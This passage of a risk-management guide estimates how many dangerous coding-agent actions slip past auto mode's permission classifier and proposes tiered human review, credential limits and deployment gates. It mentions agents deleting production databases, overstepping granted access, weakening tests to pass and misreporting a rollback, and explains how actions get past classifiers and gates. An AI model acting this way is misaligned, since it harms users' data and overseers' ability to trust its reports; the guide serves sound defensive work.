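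All four numbers have to cover the same actions. If a team counts unsafe edits to project files among its attempts, it also has to count them as misses when auto mode's classifier doesn't check them. A blocked agent's retry counts as another attempt.

Suppose a team runs 200 sessions a week and its agents attempt something dangerous once in every 500 sessions (both figures are invented). That makes 10,400 sessions and about 21 dangerous attempts a year. The table shows how many would get through at four miss rates. The 17% and the interval around it (9% to 30%) come from Anthropic's 52 real cases, and the 81% comes from the AmPermBench stress test.

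| Miss rate | Missed per year | Left after a gate that stops 90% of the misses |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 9% | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 17% | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| 81% | 16.8 | 1.7 |

17% is a reasonable starting point for ordinary development work, although it describes the March classifier. A team that often sends its agents vague requests to clean up shared jobs or old files should plan for a higher rate.

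If events occur independently, an expected 0.35 events a year still means a chance of 1 − e^(−0.35), or about 30%, of at least one event in a year. Without the gate, the chance is about 97%.

### Rare, severe losses

An average loss can be badly misleading. Suppose 49 out of 50 harmful events cost the team $2,000 each in staff time, and the other one costs $2 million because customer data is permanently lost. The average is about $42,000 per event, so 3.5 events a year give an expected loss of about $147,000. But in most years the team will lose around $7,000, and about once in 14 years it will lose $2 million, which could close a small company.

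The team should therefore estimate severe events separately, using their own attempt rate, miss rate and later controls. In the example, the chance of at least one severe event is about 7% in any one year and 30% over five years. Managers can decide whether to accept those odds, which is hard to do with an average.

Medical device makers follow a similar rule. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven advises them to assess harms of different severity as separate risks. He also warns against assessing only the worst case, because a minor harm that happens often can add up to a bigger risk.

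Some missed actions do no damage, such as deleting a table that the developers were about to rebuild. Van Vroonhoven describes an optional step that splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. A team could include the second probability in the formula as another factor, or count the harmless cases as events with no loss.

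Backups mostly affect the loss per event. If the agent can't reach the backup and the team has practised restoring it, the same deletion might cost $2,000 instead of $2 million.

### When two checks fail on the same cases

The drop from 3.5 to 0.35 is correct only if the gate stops the same share of the actions the classifier missed as it does of dangerous actions in general. It often stops a smaller share, because an action that got past the classifier by looking routine can get past the gate the same way.

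Suppose the team tests the gate alone and finds that it stops 90% of dangerous attempts. It would then miss about 2.1 of the year's 21 attempts. If the classifier also misses all of those, 2.1 harmful events remain, six times as many as the calculation that assumes independence gives. The gate would have stopped only about 41% of the 3.5 actions that got past the classifier, even though its 90% score was accurate.

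The remaining risk is higher if some actions never reach the gate. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database through the hosting company's API, so a gate on code deployments would not have stopped it. If 40% of the missed actions bypass the gate and the gate stops 90% of the others, about 1.6 events a year remain.

Human and automated checks can overlap too. In Anthropic's August experiment, people were less likely to stop the commands that auto mode had missed.

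Anthropic makes the opposite argument about prompt injection, saying that auto mode's two layers "compound". An injection has to get past both the probe and the classifier, and wording that fools the probe can't directly fool the classifier, because the classifier never sees it. This is a good reason to expect less overlap in what the two layers miss, but Anthropic's post gives no miss rate for them together. The argument also doesn't apply to overeager actions, which can happen without any hostile text for the probe to find.

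The same reasoning applies to choosing a gate. A second model that reads the same vague request may well also infer consent the user never gave. A rule that refuses any deployment without a named approver doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the request, so it is more likely to stop a deployment that the classifier misses.

A team can measure *s* directly by running the gate on the test cases that the classifier let through. A fresh set of dangerous cases would include many that the classifier would have stopped, so the gate's score on that set could be much too high.

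### The attempt rate is usually missing

Vendors publish miss rates and block rates, but they seldom publish how often their agents attempt something dangerous. Gomes and McPeak write that the worst cases appear too rarely in Cursor's normal use to build a test from, which suggests a low rate but doesn't give a figure. Vendors have a fair reason for omitting the rate, since it depends heavily on what customers ask for and which systems their agents can reach.

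OpenAI has published one of the few figures that come close. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one alert per 20,000 trajectories. At that rate, the team in the example would see about one alert every two years, while the example assumes 21 dangerous attempts a year.

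The two numbers measure different things, though. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs of misalignment, so it could miss an agent that deletes the wrong table by mistake. Many of the alerts also came from OpenAI staff testing the system. OpenAI's figure is a reason to doubt any assumed attempt rate, including the one in 500 used here, but it can't replace a measured rate.

A team can't use its block count as a count of dangerous attempts, because it includes false blocks and leaves out misses. If reviewers judge four blocks in a quarter to be correct, and the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, then about 4 ÷ 0.83 = 4.8 dangerous attempts reached the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found that more than a third of state-changing actions never reached the classifier, so a team would have to look for attempts among those separately.

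### Measuring it locally

The cleanest way to count attempts is to log the classifier's verdict on each action without enforcing it. People go on approving actions as before, or the agent works in a disposable copy of the system. Reviewers later label the actions without seeing the verdicts. Because the classifier never affects what the agent does next, the same log can yield the attempt rate, the miss rate and the false-block rate.

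In Claude Code, teams can build much of the log with hooks, scripts that the program runs at set points. According to Anthropic, a PreToolUse hook can inspect the full text of a command before it runs, and a PermissionDenied hook receives the exact input of a denied action. With enforcement on, teams can use both hooks to separate what the agent proposed from what the classifier refused.

Even a good log gives only a rough estimate of the attempt rate at first. If a team finds three dangerous attempts in 1,500 sessions, its best estimate is one in 500, but the 95% interval runs from about one in 2,400 to one in 170. At 10,400 sessions a year, that means 4 to 61 attempts. This interval is wider than the one around the 17%, so a team with little data might learn more from another month of logging than from a better test of the classifier.

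To measure the miss rate, a team can plant harmless test cases. It might leave a fake access token near the agent's task, or set up an empty database and send a request that could lead the agent to delete it. The result doesn't measure the natural attempt rate, because the team decides how often these situations occur.

A decoy's name can affect the test result. By default, Anthropic's classifier treats any remote host or namespace with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. An empty database on a host called prod-test could therefore be easier to protect than a real one on a host called atlas-2. A team whose live systems don't have these words in their names should leave them out of its decoys' names too, or list its real production systems in the classifier's settings and then test whether that helps.

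The tests should also use the permission rules that developers use every day. A narrow rule that pre-approves one script can let a destructive option through without the classifier checking the command. Anthropic's classifyAllShell setting suspends such rules in auto mode and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier. At Cursor, Gomes and McPeak ran their tests through the classifier loop used in production, including cases where the software couldn't read the classifier's answer.

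Reviewers can also audit a sample of the actions the classifier allowed, but a purely random sample is a poor way to find misses. Suppose the classifier checks 100 actions in each session in the example, or about a million a year. With 3.5 misses among them, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. If nearly all the danger lies in the 2% of actions that delete data, use credentials or touch production, the team could review all of those, about 400 a week. At half a minute each, that would take a little over three hours. Including a few known dangerous actions among them would show whether the reviewers were still paying attention.

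### How many test cases are enough

The calculation that gave an upper bound for Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks also works in reverse, to show how many cases a team needs if the classifier misses none of them. The magazine Quality Digest gives the formula:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

*C* is the confidence level and *R* is the reliability the team wants to show, which here is one minus the miss rate. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the result is 58.4, so the team needs 59 cases without a miss. For a miss rate below 1%, it needs 299.

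Good classifiers will often fail a test that requires a perfect score. One with a true miss rate of 2% would miss at least one of 59 cases about 70% of the time. A team can allow for one miss by running a larger test, with 93 cases to show a miss rate below 5% or 473 to show a rate below 1%. It has to choose the test size and the permitted number of misses beforehand, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good.

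These calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the probability of a miss is the same for each. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states these conditions for a closely related rule. Fifty-nine rewordings of "delete the old branches" count as closer to one independent case than to 59. The cases should also represent the dangerous actions that the team's agents could plausibly attempt.

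At auto mode's published miss rates, most teams would probably fail the zero-miss test. A classifier that misses 17% would miss about ten of the 59 cases. The test is still useful because the team can calculate a local miss rate for the formula and try the missed actions at the gate.

### When to test again

A new version can change the probability of a miss, so old and new results don't belong in one sample. But running 299 cases after every update would be impractical for software that changes as often as Claude Code. The team can use a small fixed set of cases to catch large regressions after routine updates, and run the longer tests only after changes that affect a number in the formula.

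| Change | Numbers that may move | What to repeat |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| New model for the agent | Attempt rate, miss rate | Logging and planted cases |
| New classifier model, rules or inputs | Miss rate | The full set of planted cases |
| New permission rules or trusted destinations | Miss rate | The cases those settings affect |
| New credentials or a change to the gate | Attempt rate, share not stopped, loss | Access checks and the gate test |
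| Longer or unattended sessions | Attempt rate | Logging |

Users can easily overlook changes to a safeguard. According to Anthropic, users who add their own rules can keep inheriting the built-in ones, which change across releases. Users who leave out the marker that includes the defaults replace the whole built-in list for that section, and could lose the rule against force-pushing without noticing. The command "claude auto-mode config" prints the rules in effect, so a team can save the output and compare it after each update. This comparison won't reveal a new classifier model on Anthropic's servers, so it also helps to repeat the planted cases on a schedule.

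### How safety standards judge acceptability

A team needs more than an estimate of 0.35 harmful events a year to decide whether to go ahead. Safety standards provide a method for deciding, but not a threshold the team can copy.

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels, according to ISO's *Medical devices* (2019). The manufacturer writes the criteria into its plan and later compares the remaining risk with them. Setting the criteria early makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

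The standard also ranks the remedies. van Vroonhoven, who led the working group responsible for it, explains that manufacturers should start by making the design safe, for example by building a device so that nobody can touch its high-voltage parts. If they can't, they should add protection such as covers or alarms. Warnings and training come last. For a coding agent, the safe design is to give it no credentials for the production database. A permission classifier and a deployment gate are protective measures. Advice to review high-stakes changes counts as a warning.

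Manufacturers must verify that each measure is in place, works and creates no new risk. They then judge all the remaining risks together, because several small ones can add up to a large one. If the total is unacceptable and can't be reduced, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. A team with twenty AI agents could miss a large total risk by approving each agent's risk separately.

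Article 9 of the EU AI Act follows a similar order for high-risk AI systems. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must add controls for risks they can't eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must be judged acceptable. Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, so a provider that chose a classifier's pass mark after testing it would not comply.

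Neither ISO 14971 nor Article 9 generally applies to coding agents. ISO 14971 is for medical devices and excludes business risk management, although ISO counts damage to data as a form of harm. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and only in high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what it is for, and an ordinary coding agent usually doesn't qualify. A company that uses a coding agent to write software for a medical device still has to meet the rules for the device.

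### Whether a disclosed risk is an accepted one

A vendor could argue that customers accepted the risk by using the product after it told them some risk remains. This argument has some merit, because nobody can knowingly accept a risk they have never heard of. Van Vroonhoven gives informed choice as the reason for telling users about residual risks.

But the disclosure has to contain enough information for a decision. Anthropic's statement that auto mode "doesn't eliminate" risk is true whether the example team can expect 0.35 harmful events a year or 17. A manager might accept the lower number and refuse the higher one, and can't tell from the statement which applies. Anthropic's published miss rates are more useful, but they leave out the attempt rate, which only the customer can measure.

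Continued use is also weak evidence that users chose auto mode when it is the default, because some have never compared it with an alternative. The person who leaves it on may not be the one who suffers the loss. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental firms that depended on it had to reconstruct their bookings, though they had not chosen the agent or its settings.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer judges the overall residual risk acceptable before disclosing what remains, so disclosure can't make an unacceptable risk acceptable. The vendor's argument reverses this order. Van Vroonhoven also distinguishes disclosure, which describes a risk, from safety information, which tells the user how to avoid harm. Only safety information counts as a control. "Does not eliminate risk" is therefore a disclosure, while Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes is a control of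 the weakest kind, because it works only if people follow it and review well.

A company can still decide to accept the remaining risk. Someone with authority over the affected systems would need to compare the estimate and its range with a limit set beforehand, then sign the decision. That acceptance covers only the version and access that the team tested, so someone has to decide again if the agent later gets a credential for another database.

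## Rules for reviewing high-risk production changes

Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes production changes but doesn't specify which changes count, who should review them or what reviewers should look at. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) paraphrases the advice with two examples, production systems and critical infrastructure. But correcting a spelling mistake on a live web page also modifies a production system, and if a team reviews every change like that, its reviewers will soon approve by habit.

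### What makes a change high-risk

Five properties of a change matter most:

- Reversibility: can the team restore the earlier state, including the data, and how long would that take?
- Blast radius: how many customers, services or records could a mistake affect?
- Sensitivity of data: does the change touch personal, financial or secret information?
- Privileges: what else could someone do with the access that the change uses or grants?
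- Time to detection: how soon would somebody notice a mistake?

The worst of the five scores should set the tier, because an average can hide a serious danger. For example, deleting a small table of signed contracts affects few records and needs no unusual access, but nobody can recreate the signatures.

The properties also interact, because an error that is detected late can be harder to reverse. If a billing change rounds invoices wrongly, the error may not surface until the end of the quarter. By then, a company that keeps backups for 30 days will have no copy from before the mistake, so it can no longer reverse a change that had looked reversible.

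Privileges are the easiest property of a change to overlook. A routine task that needs a token as powerful as the one at PocketOS belongs in the top tier until someone replaces the token with one that has narrower permissions.

This rule will put many changes in the top tier. Teams can often move a change to a lower tier by redesigning it. For example, an engineer can rename an unused table and wait a month before deleting it. Renaming is easy to reverse, so only the deletion needs the strictest review.

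| Tier | Examples | Required reviewer | Evidence | Permitted automation |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Low | Page text, internal dashboards, small fixes that the team can undo in minutes | Nobody beforehand; the service owner samples one in twenty afterwards | Passing automated checks and a working undo | The agent writes the change; the pipeline merges and deploys it |
| Medium | New features, settings for one service, upgrades of outside packages | One person who knows the service and did not request the change | The full change, its targets, test results and the undo command | The agent writes and tests; the pipeline deploys after approval |
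| High | Deleting or rewriting customer data; changing access rights, secrets, backups or the deployment pipeline | Two people other than the requester, one of whom owns the system | Plan, exact change, resolved targets, trial run and tested way back | The agent only prepares the change; the pipeline runs the approved version |

Fixed rules should assign each change a risk tier based on the files, systems and operations it involves. The agent may raise the tier but never lower it, and any change the rules don't cover should count as medium risk.

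Reviewers can misjudge the risk of a change if they go by file type alone. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises teams to treat AI changes as security-critical when they affect files that run automatically during a build or deployment, such as Makefiles, package scripts and workflow definitions. The same applies to instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, because one edit there can influence everything the agent does afterwards.

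### What the reviewer must see

The plan comes first and states the purpose of the change, the result that would make the team stop, and what must stay the same. *Balancing speed and safety*, Amazon Web Services' framework for controlling coding agents, recommends listing the behaviour that must stay the same when fixing a bug. Reviewers can check the change against that list when an agent has also tidied up code that nobody mentioned.

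The second item is the exact change, meaning every altered file and every command that will run. OWASP warns that reviewers focus on the requested change and miss edits elsewhere, and that agents sometimes make a test suite pass by deleting or weakening tests. The pipeline can list both kinds of edit automatically. It should also fingerprint the files so that any later edit cancels the approval.

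Third, the reviewer needs to know exactly what the change will act on. A reviewer can't assess "Delete $OLD_DATA" until someone replaces the variable with the actual folder, server or table and a count of what it contains. Anthropic's auto mode has applied a similar rule since version 2.1.205. Its classifier blocks forced recursive deletions whose target is a variable it can't resolve, until the user names the path or Claude writes it out in full.

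The trial run shows what the change does to a realistic copy of the system. A copy with twenty customers won't show that an update locks a table for half an hour when there are two million customers, so the reviewer should see the copy's size, the running time, and the counts before and after.

The last item is a tested way to undo the change. "Restore from backup" counts only if somebody has done it recently, timed it and worked out what data it would lose. If the team takes 4,000 orders after a change and then restores the previous night's database, those orders disappear. The reviewer also needs to know when the method will stop working, for instance because the backup expires.

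The pipeline should produce this evidence wherever possible, because an agent's own report can be wrong, as the Replit agent's report about the rollback was. AWS suggests having a second model screen the change before people see it, preferably a different model from the one that wrote it, because two sessions of the same model can miss the same problems.

If an item is missing, the reviewer should send the change back rather than reconstruct the item, so that most of the work stays with the person who wants the change. No published experiment has measured how many dangerous changes reviewers catch when they have all five items, so the list is a judgment based on known failures.

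### Why approving commands one by one is different

An engineer could also follow Anthropic's advice by leaving auto mode and approving each command, as Chad Kunsman does at Gusto. He told Vorwerck that it means weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

Leaving auto mode for a high-risk change can be less protective than it looks. Kunsman switches to "accept edits" mode, which still runs file edits and some deletions inside the project folder without a prompt. Manual mode asks about those edits, but switching to either mode restores the user's broad pre-approval rules, which auto mode had suspended. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language report *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, 43% of the command-line users who had written rules for shell commands by June had pre-approved an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. An engineer with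 such a rule who leaves auto mode to be careful loses the classifier and still sees no prompt when the agent runs a Python script against the live database.

Even when every prompt appears, a single command shows only one step. "Drop the old table" is fine if the copy to the new table finished but disastrous if it stopped halfway, and the reviewer can't tell which from the command alone. The reviewer also has to decide while the agent waits, perhaps after dozens of harmless requests. In Anthropic's experiment, habitual approvers stopped few dangerous commands.

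Filtering out routine requests helps, though perhaps not enough. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou at Nuro built a prototype that automatically approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At that rate, the reviewer would still get 20 requests from a session with 200 actions, and would see each one without the rest of the change.

People who review a whole change make one decision about finished work and can spend an hour on it. Reviewing only the plan isn't enough. In Claude Code, the first standard option for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so the classifier then checks the individual steps. For high-risk work, approving the plan should only let the agent start preparing the change, and people should decide again once the change is complete. AWS similarly recommends two approval gates, one after the security scans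 and one just before production deployment.

Command-by-command approval is still appropriate in emergencies, when nobody has time to prepare a package. Two people should then read each command together before it runs.

### Controls that the agent cannot change

Everything so far assumes that people and agents follow the rule. Systems that the agent can't reconfigure need to enforce at least five parts of the rule.

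**Credentials.** The agent's environment should contain no credentials that allow writes to production. OWASP tells teams to keep production credentials and deployment keys away from agents and to issue short-lived credentials for each task. The ban has to cover the engineer's own keys on the same machine, because the agent can use any key it can read. A team that can make only one improvement this month should make this one, because it still works when the classifier misses something and the reviewer is tired.

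Auto mode lets the agent push to a repository's main branch by default. It checks pushes more carefully if the branch's name marks it as a deployment target, such as "production", but many teams deploy from a branch called "main". A protection rule on the code server that rejects unreviewed changes works whatever the branch is called. The server can also require specific reviewers for certain files, such as deployment scripts.

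**A second person should approve each deployment.** AWS describes a step that pauses the pipeline, notifies the approver and records who decided. The approval should require a fresh login or a physical key. Otherwise, an agent running on the approver's computer could use a stored token to approve the change itself. Anthropic's default rules instruct the classifier to block Claude from approving its own pull requests, but the classifier can miss some attempts. Teams should also test the approval step with their most powerful accounts, because Amazon's two-person rule never triggered for the broad role that Kiro had inherited.

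The team should keep backups in a separate account where neither the agent nor the engineers' everyday credentials can delete them. It should restore a backup on a schedule, which also provides the copy it needs for trial runs.

Claude Code enforces fixed deny rules in every mode, but they match particular tools and commands. A rule against "terraform destroy", which tears down infrastructure, won't stop a script that sends the same request directly to the cloud provider. Deny rules are good at stopping familiar accidents, but they shouldn't be a team's only barrier.

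### What AWS, OWASP and NIST recommend

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use and many companies borrow from. Its three entries on changes cover the approval process (CM-3), the analysis of a change's effects (CM-4) and the limits on who can make changes (CM-5). NIST wrote them before coding agents existed and did not revise them in its minor update of August 2025. They are still useful, mainly because they apply to a change regardless of who wrote it.

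| | AWS | OWASP | NIST |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Who approves | A person for most changes, plus a second reviewer for sensitive ones | A person for every AI-generated change | Whoever the organisation designates, for the types of change it decides to control |
| Approval without a person | Possible for lower-risk changes | No | Left to the organisation |
| Access | Separate, narrow credentials for the agent's tools | No production credentials for agents | Limited production privileges, with regular re-examination |
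| Testing | Scans that stop the pipeline, then integration tests | Tests that the agent did not write | A separate test environment before the change goes live |
| Records | The decision and the reviewer's identity | The approver, the AI tool and the model version | Change decisions, kept for a set period |

AWS and OWASP disagree about low-risk changes. AWS wants to avoid "consent fatigue" by saving human judgment for decisions that need it, while OWASP wants a developer to understand and approve each AI-generated change before it merges. AWS sells coding agents and deployment pipelines, so it benefits if customers automate more, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

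Under CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change to control, then reviews every change of those types. A team could therefore leave low-risk changes outside formal approval if it recorded that decision beforehand.

NIST's strictest provisions are optional additions to the three entries. Under one, an automated system blocks a change until the designated approvals arrive. CSF Tools' *CM-3* lists that addition only in the baseline for high-impact systems, but it lists testing before a change is completed in the moderate baseline as well. Another addition calls for two qualified individuals to approve and carry out selected changes, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Two AI reviewers would not meet this requirement, because NIST also holds the two individuals accountable.

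CM-3 to CM-5 contain little about undoing a change. CM-2 has an optional addition on keeping earlier configurations for rollback. Restoring a configuration won't bring back deleted customer records, so a team that copies only these entries still needs its own rule for recovering data.

### What review costs

The main objection to any review rule is that teams no longer have enough reviewers. The best recent evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

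The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

If the percentages apply to the same periods as the volume figures, the number of reviews with a comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7), so people were doing more substantive reviewing than before. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9).

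The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-written changes. Both findings support the case for automated approval, as does Meta's low incident rate among the changes its system approved automatically. If reviewers have time to review only some changes, approving the rest without comment adds delay and a false sense of security.

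The case for reviewing every change rests on what such figures miss. He and colleagues warn that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Reviewers also learn how the system works, which helps when it breaks. And if low-risk changes are exempt, someone has to decide which changes qualify, and a risky change misjudged as low-risk will skip the review it needed.

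That last objection is serious, but reviewing every change doesn't resolve it if half the approvals come without comment. Some of those reviewers will have read the change carefully, though the company's records can't show how many. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, then monitoring the changes people no longer read. The company they studied began automatic approval only late in the period, after human review coverage had already fallen.

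Tiers can save review time, as a rough calculation shows. Developers at that company averaged 44 pull requests each in April 2026. Suppose 70% are low-risk, 25% medium and 5% high, and an ordinary review takes 20 minutes (the percentages and review time are invented). Reviewing everything would take 14.7 hours per developer per month. With tiers, reviewing the medium-risk changes would take 3.7 hours, giving each high-risk change two one-hour reviews would take 4.4 hours, and reviewing one in twenty low-risk changes would take half an hour. The total would be 8.6 hours, with each high-risk change getting two hours of review instead of 20 minutes.

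The team can still meet OWASP's demand for accountability under this arrangement. Every change, including those that deploy automatically, should have a named person who answers for it and fixes it when it fails. The team drops only the requirement that someone read each low-risk change before it deploys.

### One database migration from request to rollback

A migration is a change to a database's structure. Suppose an online shop stores the phone numbers of its 2.4 million customers in a column of its main customer table, and an engineer asks an agent to move them to a new contacts table and remove the old column.

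The fixed rules put the request in the high tier because it deletes personal data. The agent works in a container with a small set of made-up customer records and has no access to the live database. It writes one script that creates the new table, copies the numbers and drops the column.

The owner of the database reads the plan and asks for two separate changes. The first creates the table, copies the numbers and makes the application write each new number to both places. The second drops the old column two weeks later. Both changes stay in the high tier, but only the second deletes data.

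The pipeline restores the previous night's backup to an isolated server and tries the first change there. The agent sees only the counts, which protects the customers' data. The old column holds 2,400,000 phone numbers and the new table holds 2,387,200. The script has skipped 12,800 numbers with extensions, so the reviewers send it back. If it had run on the live system, the database would have lost those numbers.

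The counts match after a correction. The target identified in the evidence is atlas-2, a server listed as live in the company's inventory. The database owner and a second engineer approve the script's fingerprint, and the pipeline runs the script with a credential that expires within the hour. Under its default rules, auto mode's classifier should block an agent that tries to run a production migration itself, but here the agent has no credential for running one.

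Another optional NIST addition covers checking that the affected security controls still work after a change. Here the team runs this check and finds that the marketing department's reporting tool can read the new table, although it could never read the old column. An engineer removes the access the same morning.

Before the second change, the reviewers ask how to undo it. Restoring the whole database would erase every order since the backup, so the agent writes a script that recreates the column and fills it from the contacts table. In the trial run, the pipeline drops the column, adds some new customers and then runs the script, which takes nine minutes and keeps the new customers' numbers. The reviewers approve the change script and the undo script together, so that whoever is on call can undo the change at night without finding two approvers.

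The pipeline drops the column on the 17th. On the 1st of the next month, a forgotten job that texts customers about their subscriptions fails because it still reads the column. The on-call engineer runs the return script, and the job works again nine minutes later.

The two-week wait was too short to expose a monthly job, so the team changes its rule. Anyone who wants to delete a column must first wait at least 35 days and check the logs for programs that still read it.

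### When to change the rule, and how to allow exceptions

Misses like this one are the most useful reason to revisit the rule, because they come from the team's own systems. If the safeguard or a reviewer lets a dangerous change through, the team should first add a fixed control or move that type of change up a tier, and then consider whether better instructions would help. The team should review production incidents the same way even if no agent took part, since the next agent may find the same gap.

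Changes by the vendor, such as Anthropic's looser rule on pushes to the main branch, are easier to miss, so someone has to read the release notes with the team's own pipeline in mind. Setting Manual as the starting mode doesn't stop people from switching to auto mode. Administrators need a separate setting to block that.

If the local tests show a different miss rate after a new agent model or classifier version, the team should review the tiers. The team also needs a fixed review date, in case it overlooks an update.

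AWS recommends documented approval for exceptions. Each approval should record the system, the reason, the person responsible and an expiry date. Access should end automatically on that date, because a calendar reminder is easy to ignore. If a team renews the same exception twice, the rule probably doesn't fit the work and needs changing.

### A short model policy

NIST remarks that simply restating controls doesn't make a policy. Somebody has to fill in the names and numbers. A team could start from this text and adjust the limits:

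1. The worst of five properties sets a production change's tier: reversibility, blast radius, data sensitivity, privileges and time to detection. Unrecognised changes count as medium.
2. Every change has a named human owner, whoever or whatever wrote it.
3. Low-risk changes may go live after automated checks. The service owner reviews one in twenty afterwards.
4. One person other than the requester reviews each medium-risk change in full.
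5. Two people other than the requester approve each high-risk change, and one of them owns the affected system. They refuse it if the plan, exact change, resolved targets, trial run or tested way back is missing.
6. Agents have no credentials that can write to production, approve changes or delete backups. Only the pipeline deploys high-risk changes, and it runs only the version that people approved.
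7. In an emergency, two people may act without the full evidence. They record every command, and the system's owner reviews the record within two working days.
8. [Name] grants exceptions. Each has an owner and ends automatically within 30 days.
9. [Name] owns this policy and reviews it every quarter. [Name] also reviews it within five working days of a changed vendor default, a new agent or classifier model, a dangerous action that got through, or a production incident.
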